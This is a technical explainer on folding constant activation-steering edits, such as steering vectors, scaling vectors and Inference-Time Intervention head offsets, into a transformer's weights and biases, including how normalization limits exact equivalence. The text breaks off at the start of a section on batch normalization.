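# Folding Constant Activation Edits into a Model's Weights and Biases

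## Hidden-state edits, linear layers and what folding means

Activation steering methods change how a trained neural network behaves without retraining it. While the network runs, extra code changes its intermediate numbers, and many methods do this by adding the same list of numbers every time. Folding, or merging, achieves the same result without the extra code. An engineer changes the model's stored parameters once, in advance, so that an ordinary run produces the edited numbers. This is possible because most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in linear layers, whose parameters can be changed to reproduce certain edits exactly. Other edits cannot be folded this way, often because of where in the network they are applied.

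### One token through a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each one (4,096 numbers long in Meta's Llama-3-8B). A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the network holds for one token at one point in its computation. Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table and then passes through a stack of blocks. Write h for its vector on entering a block. In the most common design the block computes

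h′ = h + Attn(N(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(N(h′))

and passes h″ to the next block. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, set out the same two steps. Attn is attention, MLP is a small feed-forward network, and N is a normalization. Attention and the MLP are the block's two branches. Each computes something from the current vector and adds it back, so a single running vector per token, the residual stream, collects the output of every branch in the model. The bare "h +" in the first line is the skip connection, which carries the stream past the branch unchanged.

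The design is called pre-norm because N sits at the input of each branch. Early transformers normalized after the addition. Kan and colleagues also describe a newer layout, used in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, that adds a second normalization at the output of each branch.

Two versions of N are in wide use. For a vector x with d entries,

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

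Here μ is the mean of the entries of x, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gain g and the shift β are stored parameters that are the same for every token, while the network computes μ, σ and RMS(x) for each token. Real code also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed the second formula in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a replacement for the first that requires less computation. The two agree when the mean of x is zero and LayerNorm has no shift.

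Inside the attention branch, three matrices multiply the normalized vector u = N(h) to give a query, a key and a value. Each attention head scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens it can attend to, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of those tokens' values. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the heads' results back to the width of the residual stream. Attention is the only part of the block where information moves between tokens.

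The MLP branch works on each token separately. In most recent models it has the form

MLP(u) = W_down (φ(W_gate u) ⊙ (W_up u))

with a gate projection, an up projection, a down projection and a fixed nonlinear function φ. Older models have no gate and apply φ to the up projection's output. That makes seven matrices per block. In the Llama code of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, five of them appear as q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, gate_proj and up_proj. The remaining two are o_proj, for attention's output projection, and down_proj. Those two matter most for what follows, since their outputs go into the residual stream.

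Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 4 (2025) surprisingly similar in structure. The changes are mostly in parts such as the position encoding, the sharing of keys and values between heads, and φ. Results about folding in one model therefore tend to hold in others, although small differences in where N is placed can make them fail.

### Affine layers and their missing biases

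An affine layer computes y = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b is the bias. Strictly, a linear map has b = 0, but practitioners say "linear layer" either way. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes affine layers from nonlinear ones, which apply a function φ to every entry. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the form Wx + b for the query, key, value, output, up and down projections.

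Many current models have no bias b. For example, vLLM's attention code for Llama leaves biases off by default. According to Raschka, leaving out the bias is an empirical choice, and it is too strong to say that normalization or skip connections make it redundant, since a bias can still shift the input to a gate. A missing bias can be treated as b = 0 in the algebra, but the model file may have nowhere to store an added vector.

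### Constant edits

A hidden-state edit replaces a hidden state y with some function of y while the model runs. The usual tool is a hook, a piece of code attached to the running model at the chosen point. An edit is constant when its vector is the same for every token, every prompt and every step of generation. The two basic constant edits are

y → y + v (adding a steering vector v)

y → s ⊙ y (multiplying by a scaling vector s)

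Scaling and adding combine easily. *DSO*, a 2025 paper on reducing bias in models, writes steering as h + λ(a ⊙ h + b), where λ sets the strength. This scales h by 1 + λa and then adds λb. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) write ten steering methods, including two of their own, in the same form, ωa + β, where a is now an entry of the hidden state. Seven of the ten have ω = 1, so they only add. One of those seven, representation engineering, computes its vector from the current input, so its edit is not constant even though it only adds.

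The idea of treating such vectors as biases goes back to activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They run the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the residual stream at one layer for each, and subtract one from the other. They multiply the difference by a chosen coefficient to get the steering vector, then add it to the stream at the same layer when the model processes a user's prompt. The method requires no training. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues compared their vectors to "virtual bias terms". The comparison is loose, because they added the vectors at only some token positions, whereas a real bias acts at all of them.

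Later methods mostly average over many prompts. Given a set of prompts that bring out a behaviour and a set that do not,

v = (mean hidden state on the first set) − (mean hidden state on the second set)

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried both this direction and the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to tell true answers from false ones. They added the chosen direction to the outputs of selected attention heads, just before the output projection. In Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, the share of truthful answers on a benchmark of common misconceptions rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

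Training can produce the vector too. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every original weight and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per block, added to the residual stream at the block's end. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, matching full fine-tuning. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 70.4%, compared with 76.5% from full fine-tuning. Constant edits can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially, which gives people a reason to store them in the checkpoint.

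### Folding and the affine rule

Folding an edit means changing the model's stored parameters so that it computes the edited result with no extra operation. The two natural places to fold an edit are the producing layer, which is the linear layer that outputs the hidden state being edited, and the reading layers, which are the linear layers that take the edited state as input. One hidden state can have several reading layers. Folding gives exact equivalence when the hooked model and the folded model have equal outputs for every input, apart from floating-point rounding. Agreement on test prompts is weaker evidence of equivalence than an algebraic proof, because two models can agree on those prompts and differ on others.

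The algebra rests on an elementary fact: two affine maps in a row make one affine map. This is also why a deep network needs nonlinear functions at all. *Edge-Centric Adaptive Neural Activation via Parametric Tanh Functions* (2026) states it as a lemma: affine layers with nothing nonlinear between them collapse into a single layer. An edit of the form Ay + v, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector v, amounts to one more affine layer, so it collapses into its neighbour. If the edit comes after the layer,

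A(Wx + b) + v = (AW)x + (Ab + v)

and if it comes before,

W(Ax + v) + b = (WA)x + (Wv + b)

In the first case, the producing layer gets new weights AW and a new bias Ab + v. In the second, the reading layer gets new weights WA and a new bias Wv + b. The edit only adds v if A is the identity matrix, and only scales by s if A is the diagonal matrix of s and v = 0.

Let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let b = (0, 1), and let the edit be elementwise multiplication by s = (2, 3) followed by addition of v = (1, −1). For the input (1, 1), the layer gives (3, 2), and the edit turns that into (7, 5). Folding an edit that acts after the layer rescales the rows of W, so the folded layer has rows (2, 4) and (0, 3), with bias (1, 2), and it also maps (1, 1) to (7, 5). If the same edit acts on the input instead, it turns (1, 1) into (3, 2), and the original layer then gives (7, 3). Folding an edit that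 acts before the layer rescales the columns of W, so the folded layer now has rows (2, 6) and (0, 3), with bias (−1, 0), and it again gives (7, 3).

Folding is an established technique that is also used outside steering. Lafond, Vasilache and Bottou (2017), in *Diagonal Rescaling For Neural Networks*, put constant shifts and scales on the inputs of a linear layer and further scales on its outputs, and gave formulas for converting all of these into ordinary weights and a bias. They wanted the better-behaved training that such rescaling can bring without adding computation to the forward pass. Interpretability researchers routinely use folding as a preprocessing step. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes moving LayerNorm's gain g and shift β into the affine map that follows, which is the second equation with A = diag(g) and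 v = β. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does the same and also absorbs the subtraction of the mean, which is another fixed linear map, but leaves the division by σ as a separate step.

*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives the most general treatment for steering. It derives the fold for edits before and after a linear layer, and states that a map folds into the layer "precisely when it is affine". This holds for practical purposes, but if W sends some input directions to zero, an edit before the layer can do anything along those directions without affecting the output, so some non-affine edits also fold.

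Folding also works for some edits that vary with the hidden state. Zhu and Khalili score a concept with a quadratic function of the hidden state x, xᵀPx + pᵀx plus a constant, and push x along the gradient of that score with strength α, which gives (I + 2αP)x + αp. The push depends on x and so differs from token to token, but the edit folds because the matrix I + 2αP and the vector αp are fixed. Zhu and Khalili prove that no smooth score beyond a quadratic gives an edit that folds in this way. The variation seems to matter for behaviour. On Llama-2-7B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers was 20.43 with the varying push and 13.47 with its average, a constant vector.

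A constant offset v can be folded into a linear layer's bias, but not into its weight matrix. No matrix W′ can satisfy W′x = Wx + v for every x when v is nonzero, because at x = 0 the left side is zero and the right side is v. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", while Xu and colleagues treat a steering vector as a change of bias. Both are right, given what each means by weights. The edit that Glass, Tucker and colleagues do fold into the weights removes the component of h along a unit direction d, so A = I − ddᵀ and the new weights are W − ddᵀW.

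### Three conditions

For an edit Ay + v to fold exactly, it is enough that three things hold.

The edit has to be constant, meaning that A and v never change. A strength that the user can adjust while the model runs breaks this condition, so Rodríguez and colleagues fix λ in the version of their method that adds no computation at inference. For tasks such as reducing toxicity, their method by default shifts only the activations that fall inside the range observed when fitting the map. An edit that moves some values and leaves others alone is not affine, so this variant does not fold into a linear layer. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a borderline case in image generators, where one vector shifts every token of a block's output but the vector depends on the stage of generation. A single set of folded parameters could not reproduce that.

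The edit also has to sit directly next to a linear layer, with no normalization, softmax or activation function in between. In an older, ungated MLP, a vector added to the output of the up projection can go into that projection's bias. A vector added after the activation function φ can go into the down projection, which comes next, but not into the up projection's bias.

Finally, no other path may carry the unedited state around the layer that absorbs the edit. Sometimes it is enough to fold the edit into every layer that takes the same input. Attention's query, key and value projections all take the same normalized vector, so an edit to that vector has to go into all three. Zhu and Khalili name only the MLP's up projection, but in a gated MLP the gate projection takes the same input and needs the same change.

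The skip connection is a harder obstacle to folding. Suppose the edit multiplies the residual stream by A after a branch has added its output m, so that the model should compute A(h + m) = Ah + Am. The branch's last linear layer can absorb the A in Am. But h comes through the skip connection, which, as Zhu and Khalili point out, has no weight matrix to absorb A, so in general the multiplication has to run at inference. An added vector v can be folded because (h + m) + v = h + (m + v), so the branch can output m + v and the skip connection stays as it was.

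## Turning an added vector into a bias

### The two folds

When an edit only adds v, the affine rule leaves all the weights as they were and changes a single bias. For a producing layer y = Wx + b, the edited result is y + v = Wx + (b + v), so the bias changes from b to b + v. For a reading layer that computes Uy + c, the edited result is

U(y + v) + c = Uy + (c + Uv)

so the bias changes from c to c + Uv.

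In a small example, the producing layer has weights W with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the reading layer has weights U = (1, 2) and a single output, and neither layer has a bias. The input is x = (1, 3), and the hook adds v = (0.5, −1) to the producing layer's output y. Without the hook, y is (2, 4) and the reading layer outputs 2 + 2·4 = 10. With the hook, y becomes (2.5, 3) and the reading layer outputs 2.5 + 2·3 = 8.5. Storing v as the producing layer's bias gives the same y and the same result. Storing Uv = 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 as the reading layer's bias instead also gives 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

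Both folds give the same output here, but they give different values of y. After the producing-layer fold, y is (2.5, 3) for every part of the network that uses it. After the reading-layer fold, y is still (2, 4), and any other layer that takes y as input needs its own correction. The reading-layer fold can also lose information. If v were (2, −1), Uv would be zero and the stored bias would not change. The producing-layer fold adds all of v to the bias, so anyone who has the original model can recover v by subtracting the original bias.

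Several vectors added at the same place become one bias, b + v₁ + v₂ + …. A vector applied at a fixed strength α gives the bias b + αv.

### Vectors added to the residual stream

Most steering vectors go into the residual stream, where the producing-layer fold works well. Write m for the vector that enters the MLP's down projection and z for the joined results of the attention heads, which enter the output projection. Adding v at the end of a block gives

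h″ + v = h′ + W_down m + (b_down + v)

and adding it after attention gives

h′ + v = h + W_O z + (b_O + v)

Adding a vector to a block's output is equivalent to adding a bias to that block's down projection, and adding a vector after attention is equivalent to adding a bias to the output projection. This holds only if no other operation comes between the projection and the addition. It doesn't hold in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which apply an extra normalization there.

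A bias on the output projection changes what the same block's MLP receives, while a bias on the down projection first affects the next block's attention. Adding v at the end of block 5 is the same as adding it at the start of block 6, so a vector added at either point can be stored as a bias on block 5's down projection. Neighbouring sites can still work equally well if the vector is trained for each one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which examines steering vectors trained for reasoning, tested two sites near the top of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector trained just after the last block's attention reached a mean accuracy of 38.8%, matching one trained at the end of the previous block. The first can be stored as a bias on the last block's output projection, and the second as a bias on the previous block's down projection.

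A constant vector v added to the residual stream can be folded into the bias of the layer that produces it, such as the down projection, but not into the layers that read it. Folding v into a reading layer means adding Wv to that layer's bias. This fails for the residual stream because each branch normalizes the stream before any linear layer receives it, and the skip connection has no bias to change. Folding v into the producing layer avoids both problems. Practical advice on bias editing can look contradictory because it often doesn't say which fold it means. Advice that the technique works only inside attention and MLP modules is correct for the reading layer, and advice to write a residual-stream vector straight into the down projection's bias is correct for the producing layer.

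If the edit instead adds v after the normalization, it can be folded into the reading layer by adding W_q v, W_k v and W_v v to the query, key and value biases. This edit affects only the attention branch, because the skip connection carries h forward without v. The vector should come from hidden states recorded after the normalization, because those in the stream have a different scale.

Steering papers often distinguish between editing the MLP's output and editing the stream after the skip connection has rejoined it. For a constant vector v, both edits give the same result, because only the grouping of the sum changes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write out both forms and note that in principle they can be identical. The forms differ when the edit depends on the hidden state. An edit computed from the MLP's output alone lacks the information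 carried by the skip connection, and if the down projection were all zeros, the edit could only be a constant. Adila and colleagues measured the MLP's output at 40–70% of the size of the whole block's output in a Llama model, and they place their input-dependent edits after the skip connection for this reason.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) likens steering vectors to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only a network's bias terms, but argues that the two receive different gradients because BitFit's bias enters before the skip connection rejoins. The proof assumes that the stream gains f(Wh + b), so the gradient must pass back through f to reach b. (The printed gradient also has an extra factor Wᵀ, which the chain rule does not produce.) An ordinary pre-norm block has no such f after the output or down projection. At strength 1, a small change in b_down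 moves h″ by exactly the same amount as the same change in v, so the two gradients are equal and training takes the same steps. The argument does apply to the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models used in the paper's experiments, where the extra normalization acts as f.

### How one bias affects every later layer

Every later block adds its output to the stream and never overwrites it. Following the skip connections back to the start, the stream that enters block L is

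h_L = e + Σ (W_O z + W_down m) + Σ (b_O + b_down)

where e is the token's embedding and both sums run over all earlier blocks. A vector v stored in any one of those biases is therefore still present, at full size, in the input to every block after it and in the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Biases at several layers add up in the last sum. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation of a widely used interpretability library, lists a function called accumulated_bias that computes this sum up to any chosen layer. The function can also include the current block's attention bias or leave out the MLP biases.

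The accumulated bias is only the direct part of the effect. Later branches take the shifted stream as input, so their z and m also change, by amounts that differ from token to token. This indirect part can be larger than the direct part. Consider a toy network without normalization, where the stream is a single number and each of two blocks adds the square of its input. Starting from 1, the stream becomes 1 + 1 = 2 and then 2 + 4 = 6. With a bias of 1 on the first block, it becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and then 3 + 9 = 12. The final value rises by 6, of which 1 is the bias and 5 comes from the second block adding 9 instead of 4.

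For the same reason, an engineer cannot combine the biases from several layers into one. In the toy network, a bias of 1 on each block gives 13, a bias of 2 on the first block alone gives 20, and a bias of 2 on the second alone gives 8, although the total bias is 2 each time. Folding is exact only if each vector goes into the layer whose output it edits. The direct and indirect effects then both match those of the hooks.

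Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for the end of each block and call these vectors "layer-wise biases". The name is accurate because each vector can be folded into its own block's down projection as a bias, provided the model file has room for one there. Llama-3.1-8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in a model of eight billion. They trained and tested on the school problems of GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 1.5% to 51.4%, ahead of the 44.5% it reached with full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 32.5% to 50.8%, slightly below its 52.4% with full fine-tuning. The base Llama-3.1-8B reached 22.1%, compared with 27.4% with full fine-tuning.

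Sinii and colleagues also tried to interpret each vector by comparing it with the output vectors of the vocabulary, to find which tokens it favours. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the vector at layer 17 pointed towards words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the one at layer 30 towards "because" and "therefore". This comparison covers only a bias's direct effect. As they acknowledge, later layers may transform the signal, which matters more for the vector at layer 17 than for the one at layer 30.

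### Offsets on individual attention heads

Some methods edit individual attention heads before the output projection combines them. If z_h is the result of head h, the output projection multiplies it by its own block of columns, W_O^h, and adds up the products. With an offset v_h on each head, the branch computes

Σ W_O^h (z_h + v_h) + b_O = Σ W_O^h z_h + (b_O + Σ W_O^h v_h)

We therefore add W_O^h v_h, summed over the edited heads, to the output projection's bias. This fold into the reading layer is exact because only the output projection takes the heads' results, and no normalization comes between them. Suppose the stream has two entries and there are two heads with one entry each, with W_O^1 = (1, 2) and W_O^2 = (0, −1). Offsets of 3 and 1 then add 3·(1, 2) + 1·(0, −1) = (3, 5) to the bias.

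The edit adds one vector per layer to the residual stream after attention, however many heads it covers. The choice of heads limits which vectors are possible. In a model with heads of width 128 and a residual stream of width 4,096, offsets on three heads can only produce vectors in a subspace of at most 384 dimensions. If W_O is invertible, offsets on all the heads can produce any vector, so editing the heads is equivalent to steering the stream directly.

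TransformerLens uses the same sum to make attention heads easier to interpret. When it loads a model, by default it moves the bias of each head's value projection into the output projection's bias. *LoFiT: Localized Finetuning on LLM Representations* (2024) first trains scaling vectors for the heads, then trains an offset, or bias vector, for each of the heads whose scaling vectors have the largest norms. These offsets can be folded with the formula above.

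### Inference-Time Intervention

The best-known example of folded head offsets is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), Li and colleagues' method for making a model's answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 question–answer pairs.

They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded each head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using four fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for validation. Many heads did no better than chance. The best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top K.

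For each selected head, θ_h is the direction from the mean result on false answers to the mean result on true ones, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's results along that direction. The offset is

v_h = α σ_h θ_h

and the hook adds it again for every new token the model generates. Li and colleagues had no theory for choosing K and the strength α, so they tried a range of values on about 10% of the questions. The score rose with strength and then fell, as the model began to answer "I have no comment" more often. They settled on K = 48 and α = 15, so each of the 48 heads moves by 15 of its own standard deviations.

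Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by declining to answer. The paper's abstract describes Alpaca's improvement on this combined score as an improvement in truthfulness. The table lists the combined score, the share of truthful answers, and the cross-entropy on ordinary web text, where higher means worse prediction.

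| Model | Combined score | Truthful answers | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% → 43.5% | 31.6% → 49.1% | 2.16 → 2.48 |
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The LLaMA-7B row comes from a test that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, while the other rows used half the questions at a time and tested on the other half. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. Li and colleagues checked LLaMA-7B's answers by hand and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

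The choice of direction mattered a lot. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, with the strength tuned for each direction, random directions gave a combined score of 31.2%, barely above the 30.5% baseline. The classifier's weight vector gave 34.8%, and the difference of means gave 42.3%. Selecting heads also helped, since shifting every head gave only 35.4%. A prompt containing example questions and answers scored 49.5%, above ITI's 43.5%, and using both scored 51.4%.

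The offsets also raised accuracy on other tests without retuning. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on a multiple-choice version of Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects. All these figures are from 2023, and the models were far weaker than current ones.

Li and colleagues pointed out that ITI adds a single constant vector per layer, whatever the number of heads, and that they could therefore store it. For each edited layer they set the output projection's bias to

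b_O = α Σ W_O^h σ_h θ_h

They could set the bias to the new vector because LLaMA has no bias there. If a model already has one, the new vector has to be added to it, since overwriting the old bias would change the model in an unintended way.

### The checkpoints with the edit built in

The project released its first edited model in July 2023. On the model's Hugging Face page, *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, the paper's first author (likenneth) explains that it is a LLaMA-2 7B chat model with the intervention "baked" in, and that larger versions would have needed a bigger GPU. Users load it and generate text in the usual way, with no steering code.

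In January 2024, zhengxuanzenwu republished the edit in *intervenable_honest_llama2_chat_7B* as a separate set of vectors for pyvene, a library for running interventions on models. Each of the 14 files holds one vector for the output of o_proj in one layer. Counting from zero, the layers are 6, 9 to 16, 21, 26, 27, 30 and 31. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes up about 8 kB, and overhead brings each file to about 10 kB. The whole set takes up about 0.14 MB, compared with some 13 GB for the model at the same precision.

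In August 2024 Justin Ji, another contributor, repeated ITI on a range of LLaMA models, including LLaMA-3, and uploaded edited versions. One is based on the original LLaMA-7B. In *honest_llama_7B*, jujipotle gives the paper's settings for this model as strength 15 on the top 48 heads.

Ji also warned that these checkpoints do not exactly match ITI with hooks. According to likenneth's *honest_llama*, the project's code repository, they differ in when the edit acts. A stored bias acts on every token, including those in the user's prompt, so Ji recommends switching the biases on only after the prompt for results closer to the original method. The fold is exact only for an edit that covers all positions. *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a guide to the method in IBM's steering toolkit, describes a setting that applies the offsets either to all tokens, which corresponds to a plain bias, or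 only to those after the prompt.

### Vectors added to the embeddings

The first block has no earlier down projection to hold v. Its input is the token's row in the embedding table, so the edit can be folded in by adding v to every row. In models that also add a position vector to the embedding, the order of the two additions makes no difference.

An ordinary weight matrix cannot add the same vector v to its output for every input, but the embedding table can. Looking up a token's row is equivalent to multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so adding v to every row adds v exactly once for each token. The table keeps its shape, and the model file needs no new bias.

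A complication arises in models with tied embeddings, which use the same table again at the end to score candidate tokens. If u is the final hidden state and e_t the row for token t, the score, or logit, of that token is e_t · u. After the fold it becomes

(e_t + v) · u = e_t · u + v · u

The extra term v · u depends on the text so far, but it is the same for every candidate token. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that softmax computes from them. TransformerLens relies on this property when it centres a model's output weights, which changes the logits but not the log-probabilities. A tied model with v folded into its table therefore gives the same next-token probabilities as the hooked model, but a test that compares raw logits would report a mismatch.

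The cancellation fails if the model applies a nonlinear function to the logits before softmax. Some models cap them, replacing each logit ℓ with c·tanh(ℓ/c) for a fixed c. With c = 30, two tokens with logits 10 and 20 end up at about 9.6 and 17.5, a gap of 7.8. If the fold first adds 20 to both logits, they end up at about 22.8 and 26.1, a gap of 3.3, so the model favours the second token much less strongly. Repetition penalties that multiply or divide raw logits cause a similar problem.

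Other models multiply the embedding by a constant k before it enters the stream. The fold then has to add v/k to each row, because k(e_t + v/k) = ke_t + v. With tied embeddings, the shift in the logits shrinks to v · u/k, which still cancels in an uncapped softmax because it is the same for every token.

For a tied model with capped logits, an engineer can store separate input and output tables and edit only the input one, but this requires storing a second large matrix. Models with a learned table of position vectors, such as GPT-2, don't need the second matrix, because the engineer can add v to every row of the position table instead. Each token also receives exactly one row of that table, so the edit has the same effect on the stream without changing the table used to compute the output scores.

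## How normalization limits the equivalence

Because each branch normalizes its input, a constant vector v added to the residual stream cannot be folded exactly into the layers that read the stream. The norm divides each token's vector by that vector's size, so the same v produces a larger shift for some tokens than for others. The more the shift varies across tokens, the less accurate an approximate fold would be.

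### A constant vector before RMSNorm

Leave out the learned gain for now and write N(h) = h/σ. Here σ = ‖h‖/√d is the token's root mean square, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. With v added, the norm divides by a different number:

RMS(h + v)² = σ² + 2(h · v)/d + ‖v‖²/d

If v is short compared with h, the last term is negligible and the new divisor is about σ(1 + h · v/‖h‖²). Dividing h + v by this, and again dropping terms that contain v twice, gives

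N(h + v) ≈ N(h) + (1/σ)(I − hhᵀ/‖h‖²)v

The second term is the shift that v causes after the norm, and it depends on h in two ways. The factor 1/σ makes the shift smaller for longer hidden states. The matrix in brackets removes the part of v that points along h, because changing only the length of h does not change RMSNorm's output. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the same two factors in its analysis of how small disturbances spread through a transformer.

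The table shows the effect of v = (2, 0) on four hidden states with two entries each.

| h | N(h) | N(h + v) | Exact shift | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.849, 1.131) | (1.104, 0.883) | (0.256, −0.248) | (0.362, −0.272) |
| (30, 40) | (0.849, 1.131) | (0.883, 1.104) | (0.035, −0.027) | (0.036, −0.027) |
| (5, 0) | (1.414, 0) | (1.414, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 5) | (0, 1.414) | (0.525, 1.313) | (0.525, −0.101) | (0.566, 0) |

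The first two hidden states point the same way, so RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich describe as invariant to scale, maps them to the same vector. Yet adding v moves the normalized output of the first seven to nine times as far as that of the second. The last two hidden states have the same length as (3, 4) but different directions, and v has no effect on the normalized output of one and its largest effect on that of the other.

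*A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (Lei, 2026) bounds the error of the estimate. If v is at most a fraction η of the length of h, the error is at most 3η²/(1 − η)² of the length of the normalized vector. That is 0.8% for η = 0.05 and 3.7% for η = 0.1. In the table, v is 40% of the length of (3, 4), so the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, but the actual error is about 8%. For (30, 40), the actual error is about 0.1%. Adila and colleagues use a similar first-order formula for steering before a LayerNorm, and recommend small edits to keep it valid. Even with a small edit, though, the shift isn't constant, because the estimate depends on h.

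Examples with two-entry vectors exaggerate how much direction matters. In a model with d = 4,096, a randomly chosen v has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along h, so the matrix in brackets hardly changes it. Most of the variation between tokens then comes from σ. A steering vector with a large component along the average hidden state would lose more of its length.

LayerNorm behaves similarly, but it also removes the mean of v. With h_c for h minus its mean, σ now the standard deviation of h, and 1 for the vector of ones, its first-order shift is

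(1/σ)(I − 11ᵀ/d − h_c h_cᵀ/‖h_c‖²)v

Adding a vector whose entries are all equal has no effect after LayerNorm, whatever its size, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. It does have an effect after RMSNorm, which skips that step. Both norms then multiply the shift element by element by the gain g.

### What this means for the two folds

Folding v backward, into the bias of the layer that produces h, is still exact. The norm receives h + v whether a hook or the bias adds v, so its output is the same in both models even though it is nonlinear.

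Folding v forward is not exact in general, because no single vector added after the norm has the same effect as adding v before it. The best approximation is to average the shift over many tokens and store W times that average as the reading layer's bias. For (3, 4) and (30, 40), the average shift is (0.145, −0.137), which is roughly half the correct shift for the first token and four to five times the correct shift for the second. This would also have to be repeated for both norms in every later block and for the final norm before the output. There is rarely a reason to accept that error when the producing layer can hold v exactly.

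### Edits made after the norm

After a norm has divided by σ, the rest of it is a fixed affine map. Write n(x) for the normalized vector before the gain, so that LayerNorm outputs g ⊙ n(x) + β. Then

g ⊙ n(x) + β + v = g ⊙ n(x) + (β + v)

s ⊙ (g ⊙ n(x) + β) = (s ⊙ g) ⊙ n(x) + s ⊙ β

A vector added to a normalization layer's output can be folded into the layer's shift β, and a scaling vector can be folded in by multiplying both the gain and β by it. Either change applies to every layer that reads the output. RMSNorm has a gain but no β, so a scaling vector can still be folded into the gain, but an added vector has to go into the biases of the layers that read the output.

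Implementations can differ in how they store the gain. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Gemma 2 stores γ but multiplies by 1 + γ. To scale the norm's output by s, an engineer therefore has to replace γ with s ⊙ (1 + γ) − 1. Storing s ⊙ γ would give the wrong result without raising an error.

By the affine rule, the gain and shift can in turn move into the next layer:

W(g ⊙ n(x) + β) + b = (W diag(g)) n(x) + (Wβ + b)

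For this reason, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) leaves the gain out of its equations for Llama models. *ConQuR* (2026), which is about storing activations at low precision, merges the gain into the weights before rotating the hidden states, because the rotation would otherwise mix the entries that the gain scales separately.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives seven rules for moving edits through a transformer, including the equation above. That equation works in pre-norm blocks because the norm's output goes only to linear layers, all of which the engineer can change. In the original post-norm design, the normalized vector also travels along the skip connection, so folding the gain forward changes the model's output. At the end of the model, the final norm's gain can move into the output matrix unless the embeddings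 are tied.

Moving the gain into the next weights also changes what a steering vector means. If someone records a vector v′ after the norm in the folded model, the equivalent vector in the original model is g ⊙ v′, since W diag(g)v′ = W(g ⊙ v′). This applies to vectors recorded with TransformerLens when it folded norms by default on loading a model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that the library deprecated its HookedTransformer class in April 2026 and removed it in September. The class's replacement keeps the original weights unless the user requests the old behaviour.

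LayerNorm's mean subtraction can be folded into the layers before it. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less compute. If every layer that writes to the hidden state has centred weights and a centred bias, the hidden state already has zero mean when it reaches the norm. Anyone who adds a steering vector to a model converted this way must also subtract the vector's mean, because RMSNorm doesn't remove it as LayerNorm would have.

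### Batch normalization folds completely

Batch normalization, common in image networks, looks almost the same as LayerNorm on paper:

BN(y) = g ⊙ (y − μ)/√(τ² + ε) + β

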